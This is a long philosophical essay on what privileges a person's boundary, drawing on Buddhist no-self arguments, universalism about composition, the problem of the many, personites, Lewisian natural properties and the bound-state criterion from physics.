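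Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, examines Williams's, Siderits's and John Pettit's reconstructions of the argument and finds none convincing. There is some historical support for this verdict. *Two concepts of altruism* (Love of All Wisdom, 2010) notes that the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa also rejected the ordinary view of the self but did not use this to justify altruism. He thought a person's main goal was their own liberation from suffering.

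Harris suggests that the verses are material for meditation, meant to change how people feel. Candrakīrti, a philosopher of the same Madhyamaka school as Śāntideva, also doubted that a change of belief would be enough. According to *Candrakīrti on the Use and Misuse of the Chariot Argument*, he mocked the idea that giving up belief in a permanent self would stop people from identifying with an "I".

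In later work, Harris (2018) considers Susan Wolf's objection to Parfit that his theory of what persons are does not tell us how to treat them. Harris thinks the objection probably succeeds against Parfit and also applies to Śāntideva, but that Buddhists can answer it with their claims about impermanence and suffering. If taking the person too seriously causes suffering, as Buddhists believe, then everyone has a reason to do so less. This reason depends on how attachment affects people, which is partly a question for psychology.

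### If nothing is ultimately real

Madhyamaka philosophers disagree with Vasubandhu and think that even atoms and moments of consciousness have no intrinsic nature, so nothing is ultimately real in his sense. They call this lack of intrinsic nature *emptiness*. They still accept that pots and persons exist conventionally, so emptiness does not mean that nothing exists at all.

Emptiness makes the argument about ownerless suffering harder to defend. Madhyamaka philosophers hold that pains and persons are both only conventionally real. Śāntideva belonged to this school, so he could not argue that pain is ultimately real and Ana is not, and that therefore only the pain matters.

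Siderits's definition of conventional truth doesn't work for Madhyamaka either, because it depends on how ultimately real things are arranged, and Madhyamaka holds that there are none. A Madhyamaka philosopher needs another way to distinguish conventional truths like "Ana is in pain" from falsehoods like "Ana is a teapot". But unlike the mereological nihilist, she doesn't need matter to consist of simples.

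If Madhyamaka is right, it seems no boundary is objective. The Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.2* reproduces a verse in which Śāntideva says that the ultimate is beyond the reach of the intellect and that the intellect is conventional. Any boundary we could describe would then be conventional, whether Wyoming's border, Ana's skin or the surface of an atom.

Love of All Wisdom's *Where Buddhists agree on metaphysics* (2025) argues that accepting emptiness rather than another Buddhist view makes little practical difference, and that the important step, which Buddhist schools share, is to recognise that conventional truth is merely conventional. But if every boundary is conventional, calling Ana's boundary conventional does not distinguish it from any other. It also does not explain why a legislature could move Wyoming's border by passing a law but could not make Ben feel Ana's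 toothache that way. A Madhyamaka philosopher can accept this difference as a conventional truth about what causes what.

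## What follows if every collection composes something

Universalists and Madhyamaka philosophers both treat all boundaries equally, but universalists do so because they believe every boundary contains a real object, however odd its shape.

### Islands, incars and solar systems

Apart from the argument from vagueness, the main argument for universalism is that any shorter list of objects would be arbitrary. A standard example compares islands with "incars". While a car is in a garage, the supposed incar has the same matter and location as the car, but it stops existing if the car leaves. Hardly anyone believes in incars. Yet an island seems to stop existing when the sea covers it, even if the rock stays exactly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows:

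1. There are islands.
2. No difference between islands and incars could explain why there are islands but no incars.
3. If no difference could explain this, then if there are islands, there are incars.
4. So there are incars.

A nihilist rejects the first premise. A defender of common sense can reject the second by saying that a flooded island still exists but is no longer an island, just as someone who graduates stops being a student without ceasing to exist. This is convincing for islands, but she needs a similar answer for every other ordinary object that resembles a strange one.

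Another reply is that things exist only relative to a conceptual scheme, as Ernest Sosa holds. On such a view, islands exist relative to our scheme and incars relative to another that is equally good, so islands have no special status. Van Cleve (2008), in *The Moon and Sixpence*, objects that on one possible scheme all of these objects exist. If that scheme is as good as the others, the relativist hasn't avoided the strange objects.

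Incars go beyond universalism, which implies that the car's atoms compose something, but not that they compose both a car, which can leave the garage, and an incar, which can't. The corresponding argument for universalism compares trout-turkeys with solar systems. If a solar system can exist although its parts are millions of miles apart, distance alone can't prevent a trout-turkey from existing. An opponent can answer that gravity holds the solar system together, but she then has to say how strongly things must be held together to compose something.

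Van Cleve thinks the obvious conditions for composition give the wrong results. If the condition were that the parts touch, there would be no printed letter "i", because the dot is separate from the stem, but there would be an object consisting of the Eiffel Tower, his nose and a corridor of air between them. If the condition were that the parts move together, a cow and her newborn calf might compose something, while a house of carefully piled stones might not exist. Markosian avoids the need for a condition by treating facts about composition as brute. Van Cleve finds this as hard to accept as the idea that, for no reason, snow becomes a new object when rolled into a ball but not when pressed into a disc.

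He also tries to make universalism less surprising. Anyone who accepts that there is a parcel of matter consisting of the moon and six pennies already agrees with him, even if she doesn't think of it as much of a thing. This makes universalism easier to believe, but it also makes existence less significant. If saying that Ana and her phone compose something adds so little, we can't learn much from it about where Ana ends.

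### Whether a table is older than its carpenter

Suppose the atoms of a kitchen table were scattered across a continent a thousand years ago. According to universalism, they composed something even then, which we can call Scatter. The view that Scatter lasts only while its atoms keep exactly the same arrangement is implausibly strict. The only other option that doesn't seem arbitrary is that Scatter lasts as long as its atoms do. If so, Scatter still exists and now has exactly the same parts and location as the table. If two objects can't share all their parts and their location, Scatter is the table. But then the table existed a thousand years ago, before anyone made it. Critics conclude that universalism is false.

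One reply is that the object is that old but only recently became a table, just as a headmistress existed before she was a headmistress. Another is that Scatter is not the table, and that two objects can share all their parts. A third is that Scatter stopped existing when the table came into existence. Lewis and others think that objects have *temporal parts*, such as the table-on-Monday, as well as spatial parts, such as a table's legs. They can say that Scatter and the table are different objects that share their present temporal parts, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac.

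Van Cleve discusses a similar argument for restricted composition, based on persons, and considers it powerful. If Ana is a composite object, nihilism is false. If she will stop existing when her parts scatter, universalism also seems false, because it implies that her parts will still compose something afterwards. A universalist could say that Ana survives her death as particles spread through the biosphere, or that she was never a composite object.

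The universalist could also say that Ana's parts compose two things: a mere sum, which survives the scattering, and Ana, who exists only while she is alive or conscious. Van Cleve calls an object like Ana a "supersum". As he points out, we can then ask when some things compose a supersum, and an obvious answer is "only when their activity constitutes a life". The universalist can still say that all collections compose something, but she needs a restriction very like van Inwagen's to explain why Ana stops existing when she does.

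### Beer, fins and feathers

Some universalists say that ordinary speakers are tacitly talking only about ordinary things. They point out that we rarely use "there is" without restriction. Someone who looks in the fridge and says "There's no beer" doesn't mean that there is no beer anywhere. Similarly, someone who says that nothing has both fins and feathers may not be denying that there are trout-turkeys.

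Critics answer that the two speakers would react differently if you took them literally. The person at the fridge would protest that she didn't mean there was no beer anywhere. The person who said that nothing has both fins and feathers would probably say that she did mean nothing at all. This is the usual test for a hidden restriction, and it suggests that the second speaker's claim doesn't have one. A universalist may do better to admit that people are mistaken and explain why. On her view, the strange objects already exist, and our conventions only determine which objects we notice.

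### What could privilege Ana's boundary

If Ana, Ana-plus-phone and Ana-minus-one-atom all exist, existence does not privilege any of their boundaries. An observer could still have a good reason to choose one, but the choice would depend on the observer's purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a lift can carry Ana needs to include everything she is holding. A microbiologist studying human cells leaves out the bacteria in her gut, while a surgeon may want to count her pacemaker.

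Shared practice is more stable. A community might treat damage to a pacemaker as an injury to a person and damage to a phone as damage to property. The boundary between person and property would be conventional, like Wyoming's border, because the community could change the rule.

Ana's own interests seem different because she can suffer and a phone cannot, but a universalist also has to say whether Ana-plus-phone suffers, since it contains her brain. If a thing suffers whenever it has a suffering part, the fusion of Ana and the Eiffel Tower also suffers, so suffering does not privilege Ana. If every part has to contribute to the suffering, her hair and perhaps her legs fall outside the boundary. We can't find the boundary by asking what Ana cares about either, since she may care more about Ben than about her own appendix.

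Facts about unity might be more useful. Ana's cells keep one another alive, and her toothache and the sound of a bell can be part of one experience. On the ordinary view, the phone is not involved in either. If such facts pick out a boundary, that boundary is objective because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

It is less clear whether a boundary that depends on Ana's interests can be objective, since an objective boundary must be privileged independently of anyone's interests, including hers. If a boundary depended on Ana wanting her phone to count as part of her, it would be conventional. But a boundary might instead be privileged because the thing inside it can be hurt, and that thing could be hurt even if Ana had never thought about boundaries and everyone else drew them differently. The definition is meant to exclude interests in how to divide the world, and the capacity to be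 hurt is not one of them. It therefore seems reasonable to count this second kind of boundary as objective, provided that there is a fact about which of the overlapping objects can be hurt.

If every collection composes something, the existence of a fusion cannot make its boundary privileged. A universalist can still distinguish boundaries without appealing to observers' interests, because some fusions hold together, live or feel and others do not. But some fact distinguishes every boundary, if only the fact about exactly which atoms are inside, so the universalist needs a reason to give more weight to life or feeling. If the only reason is that people care about them, then which boundaries are privileged still depends on observers' interests. Some philosophers try to avoid this by arguing that certain properties are more natural than others.

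### The problem of the many

Suppose Ana is sitting in a chair and 20 atoms on her skin are coming loose, so that each is neither definitely part of her nor definitely not. Each of the 20 can be included or left out, so 2^20, or 1,048,576, different collections contain all the atoms that are definitely hers. According to universalism, each collection composes something, and each resulting object looks like a person sitting in the chair. If all these objects are persons, the chair holds more than a million people, and if none of them is, there may be no person in the chair.

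Peter Unger raised this problem in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, he concluded that there are no clouds, because our concept of a cloud has inconsistent presuppositions, and the same reasoning applies to people. He has since changed his mind. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, he writes that he blushes to recall those arguments, and he treats his own existence as undeniable.

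The original version of the problem did not depend on vagueness, though vagueness makes it vivid. Jones (2010) says in *Too Many Cats* that Lewis subtly altered the puzzle when he introduced vagueness. Unger's version uses exactly matched candidates. Of Ana's 1,048,576 candidates, 184,756 include exactly ten of the loose atoms. If those atoms are all of one kind, these candidates have the same number of atoms and the same mass, so we could not use either to tell which one is Ana.

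Some philosophers accept that there are a million people in the chair. They can again appeal to tacit restriction to explain why we say there is only one. Hud Hudson points out the strange consequence that whenever Ana raises her arm, all the others must raise theirs. Normally, if two people could never act differently from each other, we would say that at most one of them was acting freely.

Unger is not troubled by having many overlapping bodies. If he eats a piece of chocolate, he thinks we can say that one process of digestion is going on or that billions are, and it matters little which we say. But he finds it incredible that billions of experiencers are tasting the chocolate. He suggests that this may favour a form of dualism in which one non-physical self interacts equally with all the bodies. That would give the right number of experiencers, though a dualist would still have to explain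 why so many brains produce only one self. A materialist can reply that the brains share almost all their neurons, and that the shared neural activity happens only once. If we count experiences by the activity that produces them, there is one taste of chocolate, however many fusions contain the neurons. Unger would deny that we can treat experience so much like digestion.

Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, offers two solutions and combines them. On the supervaluationist solution, every way of making "person" precise applies the word to exactly one of the million candidates. "There is exactly one person in the chair" is true on every such way, which makes it true, although no candidate is definitely the person. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

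On his other solution, all the candidates are persons, but they are almost identical. Any two of them differ by at most 20 atoms and share all the rest. In everyday life we count things that overlap this much as one, so saying there is one person is close enough to the truth. Critics reply that we can also count strictly, and that strict counting still seems to give one person.

Almost-identity works less well for larger differences. Lewis imagines that Fred's house could include the attached garage or leave it out. The two candidates are not almost identical, but Fred has only one house. The case of Ana with and without her pacemaker is similar, and here the supervaluationist solution seems better, since there is one person whichever way we decide. López de Sa, in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014), prefers to avoid supervaluation. He draws on another of Lewis's examples,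 in which we count only the triangles in a figure that don't overlap. Counting this way gives Fred one house, but it gives the wrong answer for conjoined twins.

Some philosophers object that supervaluation makes it arbitrary which object is a person. They think something should make one object a mountain and the nearly identical rocks around it not mountains, but each precisification just picks one. A supervaluationist can answer that the range of admissible candidates need not be arbitrary, even though the choice within it is. Lewis writes that "no handy joint in nature" picks out one of his cat-candidates from the rest, but something might still distinguish all million of Ana's candidates from every object that includes her phone. An objective boundary could then be slightly blurred, as the edge of a mountain is.

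The number of candidates also matters for ethics. If every candidate is a separate victim when Ana is in pain, one more loose atom would double the number of victims. Suppose Ben is in pain too, and his flaking skin gives him more loose atoms than Ana. Nobody would accept that as a reason to treat him first. A universalist therefore needs to count pains or persons without counting overlapping candidates separately.

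### The personite problem

Universalism creates a similar problem over time if people have temporal parts. Ana's temporal parts from her birth until the end of October compose something, even if she lives for another fifty years. Mark Johnston calls these objects *personites*, person-like things that coincide with a person for only part of her life. In *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?*, Noonan notes that some views without temporal parts also imply that personites exist, because those views allow shorter-lived things to coincide with a person without being parts of her.

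Johnston and Eric Olson argue that personites would have bizarre moral consequences. Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, describes Johnston's example of someone who endures the drudgery of learning Hungarian before a holiday in Hungary. Suppose Ana studies in October and travels in November. The holiday makes up for her boredom, so she seems to wrong nobody, but a personite that ends in October gets the boredom without the holiday. Similarly, if Ana goes to prison for a crime she committed ten years ago, a personite that began five years ago goes to prison too, although it is innocent.

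The argument assumes that personites have moral status. If Ana had died at the end of October, something just like the October personite would have been a person. It would be strange if the October personite lacked a person's claims merely because Ana went on living. Noonan adds that ordinary morality doesn't allow a being that can suffer to lose its moral status because of its relation to something else.

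One could insist that only the longest series of suitably connected temporal parts has moral status. That would privilege the beginning and end of Ana's life without appealing to observers' interests, but it requires rejecting Noonan's principle. *Johnston’s Puzzle about Personites* discusses this reply and another that relies on our judgements about cases. Even if an oracle told us that people have temporal parts, we would still think that Mark may make himself learn Hungarian but his neighbour may not enrol him in a class without his consent. This suggests that our confidence in ordinary prudence doesn't depend on a theory of persistence, but it doesn't explain why the personite has no complaint.

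In *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, Kaiserman accepts Johnston's argument against the view that a person is a whole series of temporal parts, but thinks it fails against *stage theory*. According to stage theory, "Ana" refers to a momentary stage, and "Ana will enjoy Hungary" is true if a suitably related later stage enjoys Hungary. Noonan replies that both theories accept the same objects and disagree only about what our words refer to. He imagines that someone's brain is moved to a new body between the Hungarian lessons and the trip. A stage theorist can then truly say both "I will enjoy Hungary" and "The animal here now will suffer boredom and will not enjoy Hungary". Something therefore still seems to suffer without compensation.

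Montminy and Russo argue that personites get what they want. The October personite shares Ana's thoughts, so it too wants Ana to enjoy her November holiday, and she does. Later stages continue its memories and plans, so its end is no reason for grief. Noonan doubts that this covers every case. A seven-year-old whose father makes her do her homework may have no desires about her career, and then neither does a personite that ends on her eighth birthday. An overweight dog on a strict diet probably has no long-term plans. These cases seem to defeat the appeal to desires, though one could still say that the child's later life is good for the personite whether or not it wants that life.

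Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, offers another way out, as Longenecker notes in *Is Consequentialist Perdurantism in Moral Trouble?*. Johnston, however, has argued against combining it with a belief in temporal parts. On a simple version, Ana should learn Hungarian if the pleasure outweighs the boredom, whoever feels each. But a consequentialist has to decide how often to count a pain. Suppose a life lasts ten years and every unbroken run of whole years is a separate sufferer. Pain in the first year then belongs to 10 sufferers, and the same pain in the fifth year belongs to 5 × 6 = 30. It would be absurd to think the later pain was three times as bad. If the consequentialist instead counts each pain once, the personites make no difference to what Ana should do.

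## Whether natural properties mark out some boundaries

A universalist who wants to privilege Ana's boundary could appeal to natural properties. David Lewis believed that some properties mark real similarities between things and that most do not. If he was right, every boundary could contain an object even though very few of those objects belonged to a real kind.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman introduced the standard example in the 1950s. Call something *grue* if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far was green, so it was also grue. But we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, whereas they would be blue if all emeralds were grue.

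The emeralds we have seen can't justify this expectation by themselves. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both predicted every observation with certainty, so Bayes's rule gives

P(all green | observations) / P(all grue | observations) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

The ratio stays the same however many emeralds we examine before 2100. We also can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Its reverse, "bleen", means blue if first examined before 2100, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if first examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

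In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) thinks the difference lies in the properties themselves. He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". There are far too many of them for sharing properties to make things similar. Suppose the world contained only ten things. They would form 1,024 classes, counting the empty one, and any two of the things would belong together to exactly 256. A pebble and a violin would therefore share as many properties as two matching pebbles.

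Lewis therefore distinguishes a small minority of *natural* properties. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. The *perfectly* natural ones are probably those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Others, such as being metallic, are natural to a lesser degree. He leaves open what makes a property natural. It may be a basic fact that some properties are natural and others aren't.

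### Laws, induction and reference

Natural properties would help to explain why some simple generalisations are laws of nature. Lewis thought the laws belong to whichever system of truths best combines simplicity with informativeness. Without a restriction on vocabulary, we could invent a predicate "F" that applies only to things in worlds exactly like ours. The theory "Everything is F" would then be only three words long and yet imply every truth. Requiring theories to use words for natural properties rules this out.

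The connection with induction is harder to state. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne consider the proposal that it is reasonable to begin an inquiry with the most natural probabilities. Treating all coin tosses as fair and independent is quite natural, but someone who began that way would still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row. They prefer a weighted average of many probability assignments, with more weight on the more natural ones. On such a proposal, we could start with much more confidence in "All emeralds are green" than in its rival and still learn from experience.

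Lewis also used naturalness to explain how words refer. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) responds to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true. There are so many ways to match words with things that almost any consistent theory would be true under at least one, so we could hardly ever be wrong. For example, suppose that everyone owns exactly one phone. We could interpret "Ana" as a name for Ana's phone, and "is hungry" as applying to any phone whose owner is hungry. "Ana is hungry" would then be true in the same circumstances as before.

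Lewis answers that most things and classes are not eligible to be a word's referent, or are much less eligible than others. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things. The class of green things is less eligible than either, and the class of grue things is less eligible still, but all four are far more eligible than most classes. The correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of referents against making what we say true. Putnam would object that "eligible" is just another word to interpret. Lewis replies that an interpretation has to use eligible referents, which is different from making the sentence "Our referents are eligible" come out true.

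Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism* and usually credit it to Lewis, but *Against Magnetism* (2013) argues that there is no evidence he ever endorsed it. According to Dorr and Hawthorne, his considered view was that naturalness mainly helps determine what people think, and only indirectly what their words mean.

### From natural properties to boundaries

Lewis applied eligibility to objects as well as classes. One of his examples is the fusion of the coffee in his cup, the ink in the sentence he was writing, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He calls it "a miscellaneous mess of an object", though a better one than most, since its pieces are fairly natural. It is less eligible than the sparrow, although it exists just as much.

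Naturalness is primarily a feature of properties, so we need a way to get from natural properties to privileged boundaries. An obvious proposal is that a boundary is privileged if the object inside it has some natural property that the objects inside rival boundaries lack. This works well for an electron, because an electron plus anything else is not an electron.

The proposal needs a qualification, because every fusion of massive things has a mass. Ana has an exact mass that Ana-minus-one-atom lacks, but Ana-minus-one-atom has its own exact mass, which is just as natural. The property that privileges Ana's boundary must therefore have no equally natural counterpart in rivals such as Ana-minus-one-atom. Being a person seems a better candidate than any quantity such as mass.

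Ranking objects directly would avoid this detour, but Dorr and Hawthorne see little use for such a ranking beyond helping to explain which objects are easy to refer to. They also note that if facts about naturalness could not have been otherwise, an object's naturalness can't depend on how sharply it happens to stand out from its surroundings. That would rule out the most obvious reason for ranking Ana above Ana-plus-phone.

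### Sider's extension to structure

Sider extends naturalness beyond properties. He thinks we can ask whether any expression, including "and" and "there is", matches the structure of the world. His claim that "there is" has one most natural meaning came up in the argument from vagueness, and he also uses it against Eli Hirsch, who thinks the dispute over composition is verbal. Hirsch's view, *quantifier variance*, is that none of the many possible meanings of "exists" is better than the others. On this view, whether scattered objects exist depends on what we mean by "exist", just as whether the pope is a bachelor depends on what we mean by "bachelor".

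Sider accepts that these meanings are available but denies that they are equally good. We could also have used the word "electron" differently, but that doesn't make questions about electrons verbal. He allows that everyday English may often use "there is" in an undemanding way, as when someone says there are two ways to win a chess match. Questions about what exists in that sense could well be verbal, but philosophers could still ask them in the stricter sense.

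If Sider is right, whether composite objects exist is a real question. But a natural meaning for "there is" does not favour any of the eight candidate boundaries around Ana over the others, so natural properties have to do that.

### How persons score

Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties alone. He says the chains of definitions are long for cats, pencils and puddles, but much longer for utterly miscellaneous classes.

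"Electron" has a short definition in terms of mass, charge and spin, but a definition of "person" in the vocabulary of physics would be far longer. An adult body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms, so a list of their positions would need about that many clauses, and it would describe only one person at one instant. A definition has to cover everyone, at every age and in every posture. One that mentions cells, organs and memories would presumably be much shorter, but each of these words would need its own definition in physical terms.

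Now suppose we define "person-minus" as applying to whatever remains of a person when we leave out the atom farthest from her centre. If L stands for the length of the shortest definition and c for the length of the clause about leaving out the atom, then

L(person-minus) ≤ L(person) + c.

If we can also define "person" from "person-minus" by adding a clause of similar length that puts the atom back, the inequality holds in the other direction too, so the two definitions differ in length by at most about c. If the definition of "person" takes a million words and the clause takes twenty, the difference is at most 0.002%.

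We would expect this of candidates that differ by a single atom, but the same reasoning applies to larger differences. "A person together with whatever she is holding" is only a few words longer than "person", so Ana-plus-phone is almost as natural as Ana. If we ignore such small differences in length, naturalness doesn't exclude the phone. If we count them, it excludes the phone but may also select one exact set of atoms because its definition is a few symbols shorter. A person's boundary seems unlikely to depend on such a small difference, especially as Dorr and Hawthorne doubt that there is one correct way to measure simplicity.

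They also discuss a measure of naturalness based on dissimilarity. On one version, a property is natural to the extent that anything that has it must differ greatly from anything that lacks it. "Person" does badly here too, because people come into existence gradually and lose atoms one at a time, so some persons are almost exactly like things that are not persons. A property that belonged to just one of a million overlapping candidates would do equally badly, since the others would be almost exactly like it. This result counts against the idea that a natural property could pick out exactly one of them.

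Lewis can still explain why "person" refers to people. On his view, a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word, so it can refer to something other than the most natural thing available. People had words for cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. We say that Ana went swimming while her phone stayed in a locker, and a meaning of "person" that leaves out the phone fits this usage much better than one that includes it. This explains which boundary we are talking about without showing that nature privileges it.

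### Kinds above the level of physics

"Person" might count as more natural if physics were not the only starting point. Jonathan Schaffer argues that natural properties come from every level of nature, so that a biologist's properties can be as natural as a physicist's. His view fits the way scientists explain similarity, since two liver cells resemble each other in ways that a list of their quarks would not easily show. But as Dorr and Hawthorne note, it fits badly with Lewis's idea that the perfectly natural properties are independent of one another. Facts about cells seem to follow from facts about particles. Someone who cares more about explaining similarity and causation than about keeping the list of natural properties minimal can reasonably accept this poor fit.

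Richard Boyd thinks a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some underlying mechanism keeps them together, which could explain how such higher-level kinds work. No single property in the cluster is essential, so a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. We could draw Ana's boundary in a similar way, by including whatever takes part in the mechanisms that keep her warm, breathing and able to remember. That would include her heart and perhaps her pacemaker, but not her phone. The boundary will be blurred, because parts contribute to these mechanisms to different degrees. Boyd also thinks that which kinds are natural depends partly on what scientists in a particular field are trying to explain. The mechanisms work whatever anyone thinks of them, but our choice of which ones to follow may depend on our interests.

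Daniel Dennett starts from prediction. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he suggests that a pattern is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing it point by point. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. On a grid of a million cells, working out the next 400 steps cell by cell would take 400 million updates. If the grid contains only a glider with nothing in its way, we can instead predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal.

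Treating Ana as one thing is efficient for the same reason. When she crosses a room, we can predict roughly where her atoms will be without tracking each one. Treating Ana and her phone as one thing works equally well until she puts the phone down, and then it predicts poorly. Her pacemaker stays with her, so including it doesn't cause this problem. We can therefore favour some of the eight candidates over others by how well they support prediction over a long period, which we could not clearly do by comparing the lengths of their definitions.

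Dennett accepts that two people can find different real patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate. He also accepts that the better choice depends on what they want to predict. We can also draw the boundary of a single pattern in more than one way. We could count only the five live cells of a glider in the Game of Life as the glider, or the whole three-by-three block that contains them, and make the same predictions about where it will go.

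### Whether one ranking can do all the work

So far, "natural" has been linked to short definitions, similarity, laws, reference and usefulness in science. Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven claims that Lewis makes about naturalness and question whether any single ranking of properties could satisfy them all. They find many conflicts, but they don't claim that such a ranking is impossible.

One conflict concerns mass. Suppose exact duplicates can't differ in mass, and a partless particle could have any mass at all. Each particle either has or lacks each perfectly natural property, so n such properties could distinguish at most 2^n kinds of particle. Distinguishing infinitely many possible masses would therefore take infinitely many perfectly natural properties. The obvious candidates are exact masses, such as being exactly three grams. But a three-gram object can be almost indistinguishable from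 one that is very slightly heavier, so exact masses do little to make things dissimilar. They are also hard to refer to, and a law stated in terms of them would have to list infinitely many cases. A defender of naturalness could use relations between masses instead, but would have to give up one of the principles about duplicates that led to the problem.

Negation causes another conflict. Things that aren't golden have little in common, so "not golden" is a very unnatural property by the standard of similarity, but its definition is only one word longer than that of "golden". This conflict doesn't affect where the boundaries fall, because a property and its negation divide things in the same place.

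Consciousness is more relevant to persons. Someone may think that being conscious makes things deeply similar, although physicists don't need the property. If she calls it perfectly natural, she has to deny that natural science is our only guide to perfectly natural properties. If she calls it slightly less natural, it should have a short definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, and there doesn't seem to be one in the vocabulary of physics.

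A defender can answer that it may be enough for a privileged boundary that what is inside holds together under laws that don't treat its surroundings the same way, even if no single ranking satisfies all eleven claims. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) tries to reconstruct Lewis's accounts of laws, causation, duplication and reference without perfectly natural properties. If this succeeds, we might be able to say what is special about Ana's boundary without mentioning naturalness. Otherwise, we still need to know which of the roles matters for persons when they conflict.

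### Whether it matters to carve at the joints

In *Dividing Reality* (1993), Hirsch asks why it would be a mistake to divide the world in strange ways. A community might have a word for a person together with whatever she is holding, but no word for a person alone. When Ana puts down her phone, they would say that one of these objects has shrunk. This description is awkward, but it is true if universalism is true, and with enough effort they could probably describe everything we can. If awkwardness is the only thing wrong with their language, our preference for our own boundaries is a matter of convenience.

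Sider, a realist about naturalness, thinks that people who use unnatural concepts are missing something about the world even if everything they believe is true. Dorr and Hawthorne doubt that the words in which someone thinks could matter for their own sake, but they have some sympathy for a weaker claim, that some truths are more worth knowing than others. Most people would rather learn whether neutrinos have mass than memorise a telephone directory, perhaps because the truth about neutrinos is more natural.

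According to *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023), Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2018 that realists have no acceptable explanation of why natural properties should have any such value. People who reasoned with a different list of properties, one that includes being grue, could give their list a special name and recommend it under that name. Calling our own list "natural" does not explain why they should switch to it. Insisting that the distinction is objective does not help much either, because a fact can be objective and still give nobody a reason to care about it. Dasgupta illustrates objectivity with a square, which is a square from any point of view, whereas asparagus is tasty only to some people.

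*Realism and the Value of Explanation* answers that the value of natural properties may not need an explanation, and that Dasgupta and other anti-realists face a similar challenge about their own values. This seems a fair defence of realism, since justifications have to stop somewhere, but it wouldn't persuade someone who reasons with "grue". *mind independence realism and reality* raises the possibility that joint-carving depends partly on us. If it does, a boundary privileged by naturalness would not be fully objective.

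Joint-carving may matter less for persons than it seems. An electron has a far more natural boundary than Ana, but nobody thinks we owe electrons anything. And if scientists found that "person" was much less natural than we had supposed, hurting Ana would be no more acceptable. Naturalness could help explain why a boundary is there to be found, but we need some other reason to respect it.

### A region of candidates

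Naturalness seems to provide at most a region of good candidates. If we judge it by causal mechanisms or by prediction over time, it can exclude Ana-plus-phone, and certainly her nose together with the Eiffel Tower. But it gives us no way to choose among the million candidates that differ only in the loose atoms on her skin. Lewis expected something like this for reference. He thought a sensible realist should accept moderate indeterminacy, because the balance between eligibility and use is itself vague.

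The region may also be wider than a layer of loose atoms. Lewis considers Quine's suggestion that a word we translate as "rabbit" could refer to brief stages of rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. He concedes that these may be only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, finds two candidate meanings for talk of persisting persons, one based on bodily continuity and one on psychological continuity, and holds that there is no fact about which we mean. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* describes a weak form of conventionalism on which "person" has several equally eligible candidate referents. These candidates could differ by years of a life, for example if someone's body outlives her memories.

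Even in geometry, naturalness may not select a single boundary. A closed region includes its surface and an open region doesn't, and mathematicians can define either notion from the other. Dorr and Hawthorne think it would be embarrassing to claim a definite answer about which notion is perfectly natural.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* notes that dualists about the mind may count consciousness among the perfectly natural properties. If consciousness is also all-or-nothing, and only one of Ana's million candidates has it, that candidate's boundary is privileged down to the last atom. But the naturalness of consciousness wouldn't explain why that candidate is conscious and another with one more flake of skin is not.

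## What physics shows: bound states and entangled systems

A pattern or mechanism that privileges a boundary usually depends on things staying together, and physicists can measure how firmly they are held together. McKenzie and Muller (2016), in *Bound States and the Special Composition Question*, propose that objects compose something if and only if they interact and share a *bound state*. Objects are in a bound state when they don't have enough energy to escape from one another, so separating them takes energy from outside.

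### Binding energy

The total energy E of some interacting things is their kinetic energy, which comes from motion, plus their potential energy, which comes from the forces between them. Physicists usually set the potential energy to zero at infinite distance, so it is negative at any smaller distance for things that attract each other. The things can fly apart if E is zero or more, but they need added energy to separate if E is below zero. The *binding energy* is the energy needed to raise E to zero.

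For a hydrogen atom in its lowest state, E is about −13.6 electronvolts. If the atom absorbs 10.2 electronvolts, the electron moves to a higher level but can't escape. If the atom absorbs 14, the electron can leave. McKenzie and Muller would then say there is an electron and a proton but no third thing.

McKenzie and Muller argue that this answer is precise, since E either is or isn't below zero, and any doubt about a particular case comes from the limits of our instruments. They argue that it would also explain the sharp cut-off that the argument from vagueness requires, because at zero the parts become able to separate. But Calosi (2022), in *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question*, points out that precise answers are easy to find. For example, nobody believes that things compose something if and only if they have negative charge, but that answer is precise too. The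 cut-off is also less clear in quantum mechanics, where McKenzie and Muller use the average energy that measurements would give. That average can be negative even when there is a substantial chance of finding the electron free.

A stronger advantage of the bound-state criterion is that it fits scientific practice. It applies to atoms, planets and galaxies, whichever force binds them. Bound states also have measurable effects. For example, a hydrogen atom has less mass than a separate proton and electron, by about one part in 70 million.

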